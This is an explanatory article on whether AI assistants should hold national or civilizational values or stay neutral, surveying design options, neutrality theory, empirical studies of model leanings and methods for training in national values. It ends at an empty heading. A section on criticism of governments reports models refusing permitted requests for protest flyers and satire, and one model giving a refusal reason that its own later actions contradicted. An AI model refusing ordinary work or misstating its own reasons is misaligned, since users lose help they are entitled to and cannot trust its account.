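# Should AI assistants have a national or civilizational identity, or be neutral?

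## What would it mean for an assistant to have a national identity?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or software agent that runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to produce text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. People ask assistants about history, religion, politics and their own lives, and many of these questions have no agreed answer. Some governments and thinkers want assistants to answer from the values of one nation, or of a larger unit such as "the West" or "Confucian civilization". Others want assistants to present competing values fairly without taking sides.

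In the strict sense, an assistant has a national identity when it presents the values of one polity (an organised political community such as a state) as its own and argues from them. It has a civilizational identity when it does the same with the values of a civilization. The rival design is pluralist neutrality, in which the assistant presents competing reasonable values fairly and does not side with one on contested questions. People also call several other designs "national", some of them quite modest, and this causes much of the disagreement.

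### Where an assistant's values come from

A model first learns to predict text, and in the process picks up something of the outlook of the people who wrote it. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), gives examples from early GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in a chapter titled "The Ghost in the Machine Has an American Accent". When working with texts in several languages, the model sometimes altered or even inverted the values in them.

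Post-training, the next stage, shapes a model's manner, values and refusals. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* described in 2024 how developers rate answers as more or less desirable and use the ratings to steer the model. Whoever writes the rating instructions therefore has a say in the model's values.

Some companies also write their principles down. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the company's written principles to produce training material, including conversations in which the principles matter, answers that fit them, and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else.

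Finally, a national identity could come from the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company places before the user's conversation and that the user normally does not see. This is the easiest place to put a value, since changing it requires no training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) allows businesses that build on Claude to switch off its balanced treatment of controversial topics, for instance in an app for debate practice. Claude may keep the system prompt confidential but may not deny that it exists. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity.

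### Five designs

The designs that people call national, local or sovereign fall on a scale, from the least commitment to a country's values to the most.

1. Local competence: the assistant handles a country's language, law, customs and history well, without endorsing its values.
2. Obeying local law: the assistant leaves out, or adds, what the country's law requires.
3. Local values as defaults: the assistant starts from values common in the country, and a user who asks can move it off them.
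4. Endorsing a polity's values: the assistant openly presents those values as its own and argues from them. This is national identity in the strict sense.
5. Promoting the government's line: the assistant repeats and defends the position of whoever now holds office.

A stronger design need not include all the milder ones. For example, an assistant could defend a government while writing the local language poorly. Pluralist neutrality is compatible with local competence. It is also largely compatible with obeying local law, as long as the user can see what the law has removed. It is in tension with local defaults and rules out the last two designs.

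Two tests help distinguish similar designs. The first is whether the assistant will answer from a different starting point when a user asks. If it will, the local values are defaults; if it argues for them instead, it endorses them. The second is whether its answers change the week after an election. If they do, it was following the government.

Companies rarely keep these designs apart. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on adapting ChatGPT to particular countries, calls in one sentence for local languages and accents, respect for local laws, and "reflecting cultural norms and values". This mixes local competence with something like local defaults. OpenAI later narrows the promise considerably. Localization may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and when a law forces an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user what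 kind of information is missing and why.

Press accounts of localised assistants group several kinds of adaptation together. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would fit the local dialect, cultural nuances and legal landscape. CADE's *OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries to promote democratic AI worldwide* describes the company's programme for governments as offering both localised versions of ChatGPT and national infrastructure "rooted in democratic values". The Emirates are a federation of monarchies without political parties, so it is unclear what an assistant would tell a user there about elections if it were meant to follow both local political values and democratic ones.

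The confusion matters because each design is open to different objections. A ministry that wants an assistant to repeat its positions can present this as a request for cultural sensitivity, which few people would refuse. A critic of censorship may see a request for better Swahili as a threat. The Axios article lists government pressure to adapt answers on women's and LGBTQ rights together with pressure to limit criticism of the government and discussion of its rivals. Large parts of a population may sincerely hold the values behind the first kind of pressure, while the second protects people in office. In the same article Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indicated that the company would be open to adjusting answers for different countries and would stay out of a market only in extreme cases, such as a country that wanted all gay people killed. Such an extreme limit doesn't show which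 of the five designs the company would accept.

### Whose values?

"American values" or "Chinese values" can refer to the values of at least four things: a government, a polity, a people, or a civilization. A government holds office for a time. A polity's commitments, such as those in a constitution, usually outlast governments and sometimes bind them. The members of a people disagree with one another. A civilization includes many polities and has no parliament or court that could settle what its values are, so in practice whoever builds the assistant decides what they are.

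Abortion in the United States illustrates the differences. An assistant that spoke for the government might change its position when a new president took office. One that spoke for the polity would argue from the Constitution and the courts' reading of it, and one that spoke for the people would have to express conflicting views. An assistant that spoke for "the West" would still face this problem. Johnson uses the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs, to show how people's values differ across three Western countries with broadly similar ideologies.

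### Three senses of neutrality

Neutrality, like identity, is an unclear term. Philosophers worked out its main meanings for states in a long debate over whether a state may favour one view of the good life. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) starts by distinguishing a state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the effects it can expect that policy to have. A demand for neutrality can apply to any of the three.

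Neutrality of effects concerns E. A policy is neutral in this sense if, compared with some suitable baseline, it leaves no view of the good life more successful than its rivals. Neutrality of treatment concerns P and requires the state to help or hinder rival views equally. In Patten's example, a town opens a field to any team sport on the same terms. If hardly anyone in town plays cricket, the few cricketers still cannot get a game together, so equal treatment has unequal effects. Neutrality of justification concerns I and requires that the state's fundamental reason for the policy not rest on a judgment that one view of the good life is better than another.

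Patten criticizes the tests of effects and of justification. Almost no policy has equal effects, since even basic liberties make unpopular ways of life harder to sustain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality mostly set this sense aside. The justification test is too lenient. A legislature with no opinion on whether a religion is true might establish it as the state church because it expects the church to make government more effective. That reason is neutral, but the state still favours one religion. Patten therefore prefers equal treatment, but regards it only as a weighty reason that other considerations can sometimes outweigh.

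Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, hold that the abstract principles apply to private AI developers as well as to states. For an assistant, equal effects would mean that its conversations leave no side with more supporters than before. Equal treatment would mean giving equally good help to users on either side of a dispute. An assistant that writes an essay for each side with equal care can still persuade more readers of one side, if that side has the better case. As with a state church, a government might want an assistant to favour the majority's religion purely to keep the peace. That assistant would have a neutral justification but would not treat its users' religions equally, so a government cannot prove an assistant neutral just by showing that its own motives are.

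*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that the purpose of neutrality is to earn trust on both sides of a conflict. By this standard, the best answer is one that equal shares of each side approve of, with those shares as large as possible. The paper calls this maximum equal approval. It also raises the possibility that an AI could be openly aligned with one view and still be broadly trusted. If so, an assistant could declare a national identity without losing outsiders' trust, though it would not be neutral.

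### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who build models tend to speak of pluralism instead. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a chosen perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a reference population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where P_M and P_H are the probabilities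 that the model and people in reference group g, respectively, give answer y to question x.

Suppose 60% of a country's adults think grown children should live near their parents and 40% do not. When users ask whether grown children should, an Overton-pluralistic model presents both views in every conversation. A steerable model argues for whichever view the user names. A distributional model answers yes in about 60 of 100 conversations and no in about 40.

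Each kind has a weakness that bears on national designs. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen window of reasonable answers produces false balance, that steering towards a broad group risks stereotyping it, and that a distributional model repeats common opinions more often even when they are harmful. They also ask which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and do not find an obvious one. A changed answer does not prove that steering has worked, because an assistant may answer differently when a user asks for a Kenyan view and still misrepresent what Kenyans think.

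None of these kinds of pluralism is a national identity in the strict sense. Overton pluralism comes closest to pluralist neutrality. Steerable pluralism can be used to set local defaults, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists adapting models to particular cultures as a popular use of steerable pluralism. If the developer stops users from changing those defaults, the result is much closer to endorsement. Distributional pluralism represents a people quite literally, but an assistant that contradicts itself from one conversation to the next has no settled identity.

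### Two questions under five designs

An assistant for users in mainland China might be asked, "Is Taiwan a country?" or "Should I give up a career my parents oppose?" The answers below are invented for illustration and assume that local law forbids calling Taiwan a separate country.

| Design | Is Taiwan a country? | Should I give up a career my parents oppose? |
|---|---|---|
| Local competence | Explains in fluent Mandarin that Taiwan has its own elected government and army, that Beijing claims it, that few states recognise it formally, and that the answer depends on the test for being a country | Shows a good grasp of filial duty and of what parents may expect in old age, sets out the considerations, and leaves the choice to the user |
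| Obeying local law | Leaves out what the law forbids and tells the user that the law limits the answer | Same as above, since no law covers the matter |
| Local values as defaults | Starts from the usual mainland view that Taiwan is part of China, mentions that others dispute it, and gives their case on request | Starts from the parents' reasons and ways to win their consent, and puts the user's own wishes first on request |
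| Endorsing a polity's values | States as its own view that Taiwan belongs to China, and argues for national unity | States as its own view that children owe their parents great deference, and argues for it |
| Promoting the government's line | Gives the current official wording and changes it when officials do | Has little to repeat, unless the government is urging graduates into some industry, in which case it recommends that industry |

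Each step down the table changes what the user learns about the Taiwan question. For the career question, local competence and obeying local law lead to the same answer, and the government has almost no position to follow. The important change there comes with the defaults, which put the family's claims first.

An assistant that endorsed the values of Taiwan's polity would give a very different answer about the island's status than one that endorsed mainland China's. Its advice on the career might hardly change, because the two societies share much of the same family ethic. A "Confucian" civilizational identity would offer plenty of guidance on the career but nothing definite on Taiwan's status. An assistant that followed Taiwan's government rather than the values of its polity would need new wording after some elections, because the island's main parties describe its status in different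 terms.

The career question is also harder for a neutral assistant than it looks. The assistant could leave the choice to the user, which fits what Askell and colleagues ask of Claude: it may voice concern about a risky personal venture but should respect that the decision belongs to the person. This seems to favour nobody, but someone who thinks such decisions belong to a family would call it a local value too. Askell and colleagues concede a related point about their ethical aims in general, which they describe as "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

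In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts writing editorial standards ended with a flowchart that sorts questions by type before testing for neutrality, because they judged that neutrality depends on both the question and the answer. National identity seems to depend on both too. A test using questions like the one about Taiwan would detect an assistant that follows a government, but could easily miss one whose assumptions about family life come from another country. A survey on family and religion would detect those assumptions but could easily miss that an assistant follows a government.

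## Do today's assistants already lean towards a nation or culture?

Today's assistants do lean, but the direction depends on the subject. Their descriptions of political figures differ by the developer's country, roughly as that country's politics would suggest. On sex, family and punishment, Chinese and American models give similar answers, which are closer to American opinion than to Chinese. The language of a question also changes the answers.

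### Political figures

Small changes in wording can change a model's answer when it is asked for its political opinions, so *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) measured them indirectly. The study asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, more than half of them politicians or soldiers, without mentioning that it was about opinions. In a new conversation, it then showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The models came from the United States, China, Russia, Europe, Israel and two Arab states, and each was questioned in as many of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) as it supported.

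They also tagged each person with political positions, such as a favourable or unfavourable view of the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. A single scale, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in Western languages fell towards the progressive end. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was an outlier at that end when it answered in French or Spanish. Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic speakers, were at the other extreme.

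The sharpest contrast was between American models questioned in English and Chinese models questioned in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models rated more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the developer and the language both differ, this comparison cannot show how much each contributes. Differences between regions remained when Buyl and colleagues averaged over languages, so they infer that developers' choices matter as well as the text available in each language. Averaging does not fully remove the effect of language, though, because models from different regions support different languages.

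Country of origin is also only a rough guide to a model's leanings. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are both American, yet Gemini was much more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more international in outlook than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. A researcher who compared only one model from each country could have found a wide or narrow national gap, depending on the models chosen.

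One weakness of the method is that each model judged its own prose. The researchers subtracted average ratings, so a model that rated everyone too favourably would not distort the results, but a model might still rate its own flattering account of a party leader as neutral. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well lean differently. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but could matter given how many people will use these systems.

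### Everyday morals

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models and found that the Chinese models do not resemble Chinese people on questions of private morality. We would expect them to if developers passed on their country's outlook.

The researchers gave each model the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and authority (for example, that children should learn to be loyal to their country). They also used 19 items from the World Values Survey, which ask how far acts such as divorce, euthanasia or hitting children can be justified. Each model answered every item 20 times in each condition. The human answers came from about 500 people in each country for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans for the World Values Survey.

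To compare a person with a model, the researchers first rescaled each set of answers to have an average of zero and the same spread. They then computed the cosine similarity

cos(h, m) = (h · m) / (‖h‖ ‖m‖),

where h is the list of the person's rescaled answers and m is the model's. After this rescaling the measure is the same as an ordinary correlation. A score of 1 means that person and model rank the items in the same pattern, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated. The measure picks up priorities and ignores general strictness, so a model that condemned everything a little more than a person did would still score as a perfect match.

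On World Values Survey items, all 20 models resembled American respondents more than Chinese respondents. Similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese national, narrowed the gap a little more, but most of it remained. A handful of items accounted for much of the gap. Like the American respondents, the models considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and considered corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits less justifiable.

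Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes, since the companies keep their training data secret. One possible cause is that about half the text on the web is in English. Some Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Finally, developers everywhere train models to be "harmless", a goal close to the care statements on the moral questionnaire. American respondents rated those statements higher than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings.

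### How both findings can be true

The two studies seem to disagree about whether Chinese models reflect Chinese views because they make different comparisons. Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another, while Haslett and colleagues compared models with people. As an invented example, suppose average Chinese opinion on an issue is at 0 and average American opinion is at 10, with Chinese models at 7 and American models at 9. Comparing the models with one another would correctly show a national difference in the expected direction, and comparing them with people would also correctly show that both groups of models are closer to the Americans.

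The studies also cover different topics. Haslett and colleagues left out the survey's questions on political regimes because answers from Chinese respondents were missing, so they did not test the subjects on which Buyl and colleagues found the widest gaps.

Models probably acquire their views on these subjects at different stages of training. A model absorbs attitudes to divorce or smacking from a huge amount of text, much of it the same for every developer, and general post-training for helpfulness and harmlessness then has a similar effect in both countries. But a Chinese developer, which has a legal duty to build in "socialist core values", has much stronger reasons to check what its model writes about Hong Kong activists than what it writes about casual sex. It can correct the model's answers on a few hundred sensitive subjects late in training and leave its general moral outlook almost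 unchanged. This is an inference, since neither study could observe the training, but it fits both results better than the idea that a model has a single nationality that shapes all its answers.

### Advice on family and work

People are more likely to ask an assistant whether to leave their husband than to ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas like this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on behalf of users from ten countries. They included an arranged marriage, a job abroad for an eldest child with ageing parents, and a degree that the user hates but their parents have gone into debt to pay for. For every country except the United States, each dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English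 with that sentence. The models gave 840 answers in total.

Two other language models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark for the user's country, taken from the World Values Survey, so a positive gap means the advice was more individualist than local opinion would predict. The gap averaged +0.76 overall, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, followed by India at +0.82. By topic, the gap was widest in advice about a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career. The advice was clearly more deferential than the benchmark only on whether to challenge a manager.

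Japan was the exception among countries, with a gap of −0.43. Jeripity Venkata thinks this is because the training text contains an old stereotype of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan, while modern Japanese respondents are fairly individualist.

The benchmark is too unreliable to give much confidence in these figures. Jeripity Venkata measures attitudes to divorce with question 45 of the survey, but Haslett and colleagues, using the same wave, number the divorce question 185. The resulting values also look wrong. They show Americans as no more accepting of divorce than Chinese people and less accepting than Indians, whereas Haslett and colleagues found Americans more accepting than Chinese respondents. Japan scores the maximum 5.00 on both divorce and religion. A national average could only be that high if practically everyone gave the most extreme answer, so the calculation has probably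 exaggerated the differences between countries. This may partly explain the Japanese exception. The exception remains when the marriage and gender dilemmas are left out, but two of the seven remaining dilemmas rely on the religion score.

Some of the results do not depend on the benchmark. The advice averaged about 4 out of 5 for individualism, and one of the scoring models rated the advice's emphasis on personal autonomy at around 4.6. These results also call for caution, because the scoring models may share the leanings of the models they scored, and their scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). The dilemmas also give the user's own wishes a lot of weight. The student in the unwanted degree feels "suffocated every day", so a sympathetic relative in Lagos might also suggest switching degrees.

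The comparison between languages is more reliable because it holds the dilemma and the country fixed. When users named their country, Claude's advice was about 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was about 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice showed no clear difference. Translating a question therefore does not consistently bring an assistant closer to local values.

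### Who invented the radio?

Language also affects how assistants answer factual questions on which nations disagree, such as who invented the radio. Russians credit Alexander Popov and Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages, and analysed 75,896 answers.

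Most answers mentioned a dispute, and only 4.6% named one inventor as settled fact. But the names varied by language. Popov appeared in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% of answers in other languages. Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, appeared in 98% of answers in Chinese and 79% elsewhere. The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont's rate was 15 percentage points higher in Portuguese. Nearly every answer in every language named the Wright brothers and Isaac Newton, so their rates hardly varied.

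Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant multiplied the odds of that name appearing by 1.8. A claimant who would otherwise appear in half the answers would appear in about 64% of them. The effect held when Guey and colleagues controlled for answer length. It also held when they counted only names written in the Latin alphabet, which rules out their software being better at spotting names in their original script. As a check, they included magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants are all associated with English, and found little or no effect for it.

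Users who ask in English are the least likely to hear about rival inventors. For insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting overshadows the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, 23.6% of answers across all languages mentioned only Banting. When users simply asked who invented something, 11.2% of answers gave a single name as fact, compared with 3.1% when the question offered two candidates.

This is a national leaning but not a national identity, because the same model gives Russian speakers a more Russian history and Portuguese speakers a more Brazilian one. Of the five designs, it resembles a local default, except that nobody seems to have chosen it and users don't know it is there to switch off. The study could not establish whether Chinese models also favour Chinese inventors, since only the printing dispute had a leading Chinese claimant.

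### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked at how models treat governments. The Board is an independent body that reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In March 2026 it gave ten models seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

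When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused on average 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones, with very large differences between models.

| Model | Developer's country | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
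| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

Nationality does little to explain these figures. Google's two models behaved quite differently, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama had the same refusal rate for restrictive places as DeepSeek-R1. The American models also did not protect only American interests. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Claude Sonnet 4 stated that it could not write protest flyers against any political leader, then wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against Charles III. The Oversight Board warns that models' stated reasons for refusing are not reliable.

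The models the Board tested were reluctant to write against autocrats, but its other results suggest that they favour permissive governments. When asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for permissive and restrictive governments alike. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive ones. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, but they often gave the danger to the protester as the reason. Press coverage such as Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) could give the impression that chatbots favour autocrats. "Western" is also a poor label for the permissive group, which included Chile, Japan and Taiwan.

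Taiwan is the most puzzling case. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan protects political speech well, so local speech law cannot explain the difference. The model may have learned to treat anything about Taiwan as sensitive, but the Board did not investigate causes. The Board tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' additional safety filters off, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

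### How far to trust a survey of a machine

Surveys are useful because people and models can answer the same questions, but it is much less certain that a model's answers predict what it tells users. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that making a model choose from fixed options does not reflect how people normally use it. Buyl and colleagues make the same objection and add that a model's choice can depend on the order of the options. Refusals can also exclude the most cautious models from the results. Five of the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, refused to answer some of the World Values Survey items, so they were left out of the main comparison on that survey.

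Questionnaire answers can also reflect how a model handles questions written for humans, rather than its values. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek how much each of 40 short portraits of people resembled them. DeepSeek gave lower ratings to the portraits of people who seek power or success, which Segerer connects with Chinese collectivism. But DeepSeek's comments included "As an AI, I don't have personal goals, ambitions". Gemini made a similar disclaimer but still chose "a little like me". Much of the difference in ratings may come from how each model handles such questions, and Segerer accepts that a design choice of this kind could explain it.

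Models leaned towards individual choice in both an open-ended test of advice and a closed survey of morals. This agreement is some evidence of a real tilt, because the two studies have mostly different weaknesses. The survey asked only for a number, so it didn't test how a model would advise a particular person, and the advice test used only ten dilemmas, which cover little of what people ask.

A national average can also describe a country's people poorly. On the moral questionnaire, Chinese respondents disagreed with one another so much that their average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Most Chinese people would not recognise a model tuned to that average as sharing their values.

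The same caution applies to the word "American". Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found that ChatGPT's values differ from those of the average American. Models can still resemble Americans more than Chinese people, as Haslett and colleagues found. But Haslett and colleagues compared the models with only those two populations. If they had included Swedes or Canadians, the models might have looked more Swedish or Canadian than American.

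## How are national values trained into a model, and do they hold?

Developers can shift a model towards a country's values with little computing power, sometimes a single graphics processor. But the shift is usually partial, and models trained for different countries remain much more alike than the countries themselves. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Leading assistants are far larger, so these findings may not apply to them.

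### Choosing the text

Developers can start shaping a model's values by choosing the text from which it first learns to predict words. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of a model for 34 European languages. The team first blocked websites known for propaganda. It then used software to sort the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This content filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Because it works by subject, it can also delete a sober history of the Second World War. The team ran five benchmarks on the model, but these test grammar, comprehension and knowledge, so they don't show whether the filtering changed the model's opinions.

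Leaving the text unfiltered also has consequences, because some web text comes from news outlets that governments own or heavily influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that the share from these outlets is substantial in several less-used languages and reaches 17.8% in Uyghur.

Filtering takes little computing, but it only has an effect when a developer trains a model on the filtered text, which took about 1.5 million hours of processor time for Tilde. Continued pre-training, which gives an existing model more text to learn from, takes less computing. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method to make VC-LLM, with 33.7 gigabytes of official Chinese news, regulations, government web pages and books.

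### Training on example answers

Gao and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with the answers the developer wants. Some of the examples came from foreign ministry press conferences. To get more, the researchers had one model write provocative questions about subjects such as Taiwan, a larger model answer them from China's official position, and another model discard answers that were evasive or departed from that position. This produced 64,238 examples.

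A language model then graded VC-LLM's answers from 0 to 5 for agreement with mainstream Chinese ideology, with 3 for a neutral answer. The machine-written examples raised VC-LLM's average score from 3.72 to 4.80 in Chinese and from 2.06 to 4.59 in English. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.10 in English.

The 33.7 gigabytes of official text may not have been needed. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary Alibaba model, on only the machine-written examples, it scored 4.86 in Chinese and 4.87 in English. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen started closer to the official position and an unmodified copy of Qwen graded it. But the result supports the earlier inference that developers can teach a model an official position late in training.

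The training also made VC-LLM less accurate and less balanced. Asked whether China's defence in its 1969 border clash with the Soviet Union was justifiable, GPT-4o gave several perspectives, while VC-LLM answered that it was. On the same conflict, VC-LLM followed the official position but gave the wrong time and place.

### Turning written rules into training data

China's twelve "core socialist values" are prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. These words give a model little guidance, since most governments would endorse nearly all of them. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides them into 50 narrower values and adds 257,609 rules of thumb for judging particular kinds of action.

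A model extracted most of the rules from Chinese sources, including the newspaper *People's Daily* and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. But over a quarter of the initial candidates (71,411 of 262,089) came from two mainly Western, English-language collections, after a model had removed the rules that didn't fit the Chinese framework. This suggests that much of everyday morality is shared. Forty annotators checked 36,000 rules, and a model reviewed the rest using their decisions as a guide.

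To test the corpus, the researchers had a DeepSeek model write 5,000 user questions, each based on a rule, and then answer them without seeing the rule. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, on the questions and answers. On CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgment, Qwen3 rose from 81.5% to 86.1% and Llama from 62.9% to 66.0%. Training worked less well when DeepSeek based its questions only on the names of values instead of concrete rules, with Qwen3 reaching 83.1% and Llama falling to 53.1%.

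The rules determined only the topics of the questions, and the answers came from DeepSeek's own judgment. A country that used a foreign model as the teacher could import some of that model's values, as could one that built on a foreign base model.

Models again differed most on politics. Wu and colleagues asked seven existing models to choose between actions based on C-VARC and actions based on the English-language rules. On drugs, the models nearly always chose the action based on C-VARC. On politics, they chose it 57% of the time on average, ranging from 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 86% for two Chinese models. Five Chinese annotators also averaged 86%.

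### Training on preferences between answers

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) created such pairs from a survey that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They chose 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education, and kept the questions about how people ought to live. Language models then turned each person's responses into requests for advice, each with one answer that fitted the person's views and one that opposed them.

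The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 for each of five countries, using about 18,000 pairs per country and one graphics processor. They tested them on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of how managers in 62 societies see matters such as hierarchy and competition. Training narrowed the average gap between a model's scores and its target country's by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe in between. In a blind comparison, evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country about 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had selected the dilemmas on which the models differed most, so users would probably notice less difference in ordinary conversations.

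The five models were still very similar. On the GLOBE scales, the average distance between two countries was 0.494, but between their models it was 0.089, or 18% as much. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers raised that share to 30%. The "Japanese" and "Zimbabwean" models had each moved towards their targets but still mostly gave Llama's advice.

### Instructions and steering

In the same test, Agarwal and colleagues also tried the easiest method, which is to give the model an instruction. When they told Llama which country the user came from, the gap shrank by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant.

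Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, built a set of 14,400 dilemmas about the twelve Chinese values, each with one option that upheld a value and one that went against it. They translated the set from Chinese into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, at a total cost of about $5,800. For each value, they averaged the model's internal activity on the two kinds of option and took the difference as a direction, v. During use they added this direction to the activity h at the most responsive layers:

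h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the push. This requires access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model through an online service normally cannot do it.

The researchers asked four models how closely the value-upholding option resembled their own choice, and tested steering in four of the languages. Steering raised the scores by an average of 5.87 points out of 100. Mistral-7B, a French model, gained 19.85 points in Chinese, while Qwen2.5-32B gained only 1.26 on average. On Qwen3-8B, the score dropped sharply once the steering strength, α, exceeded 1.

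It is unclear how specifically Chinese the steered values are. The rejected options represent things like nepotism, abuse of power and racial superiority, which people in most countries would also reject. In English, all four models scored at least 88 before any steering.

The models' starting positions also varied with language. In one dilemma, a county governor approves a resort that may damage wildlife habitats, citing local governments' freedom to choose their own path. Mistral-7B rated this choice 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

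### Do the values carry over?

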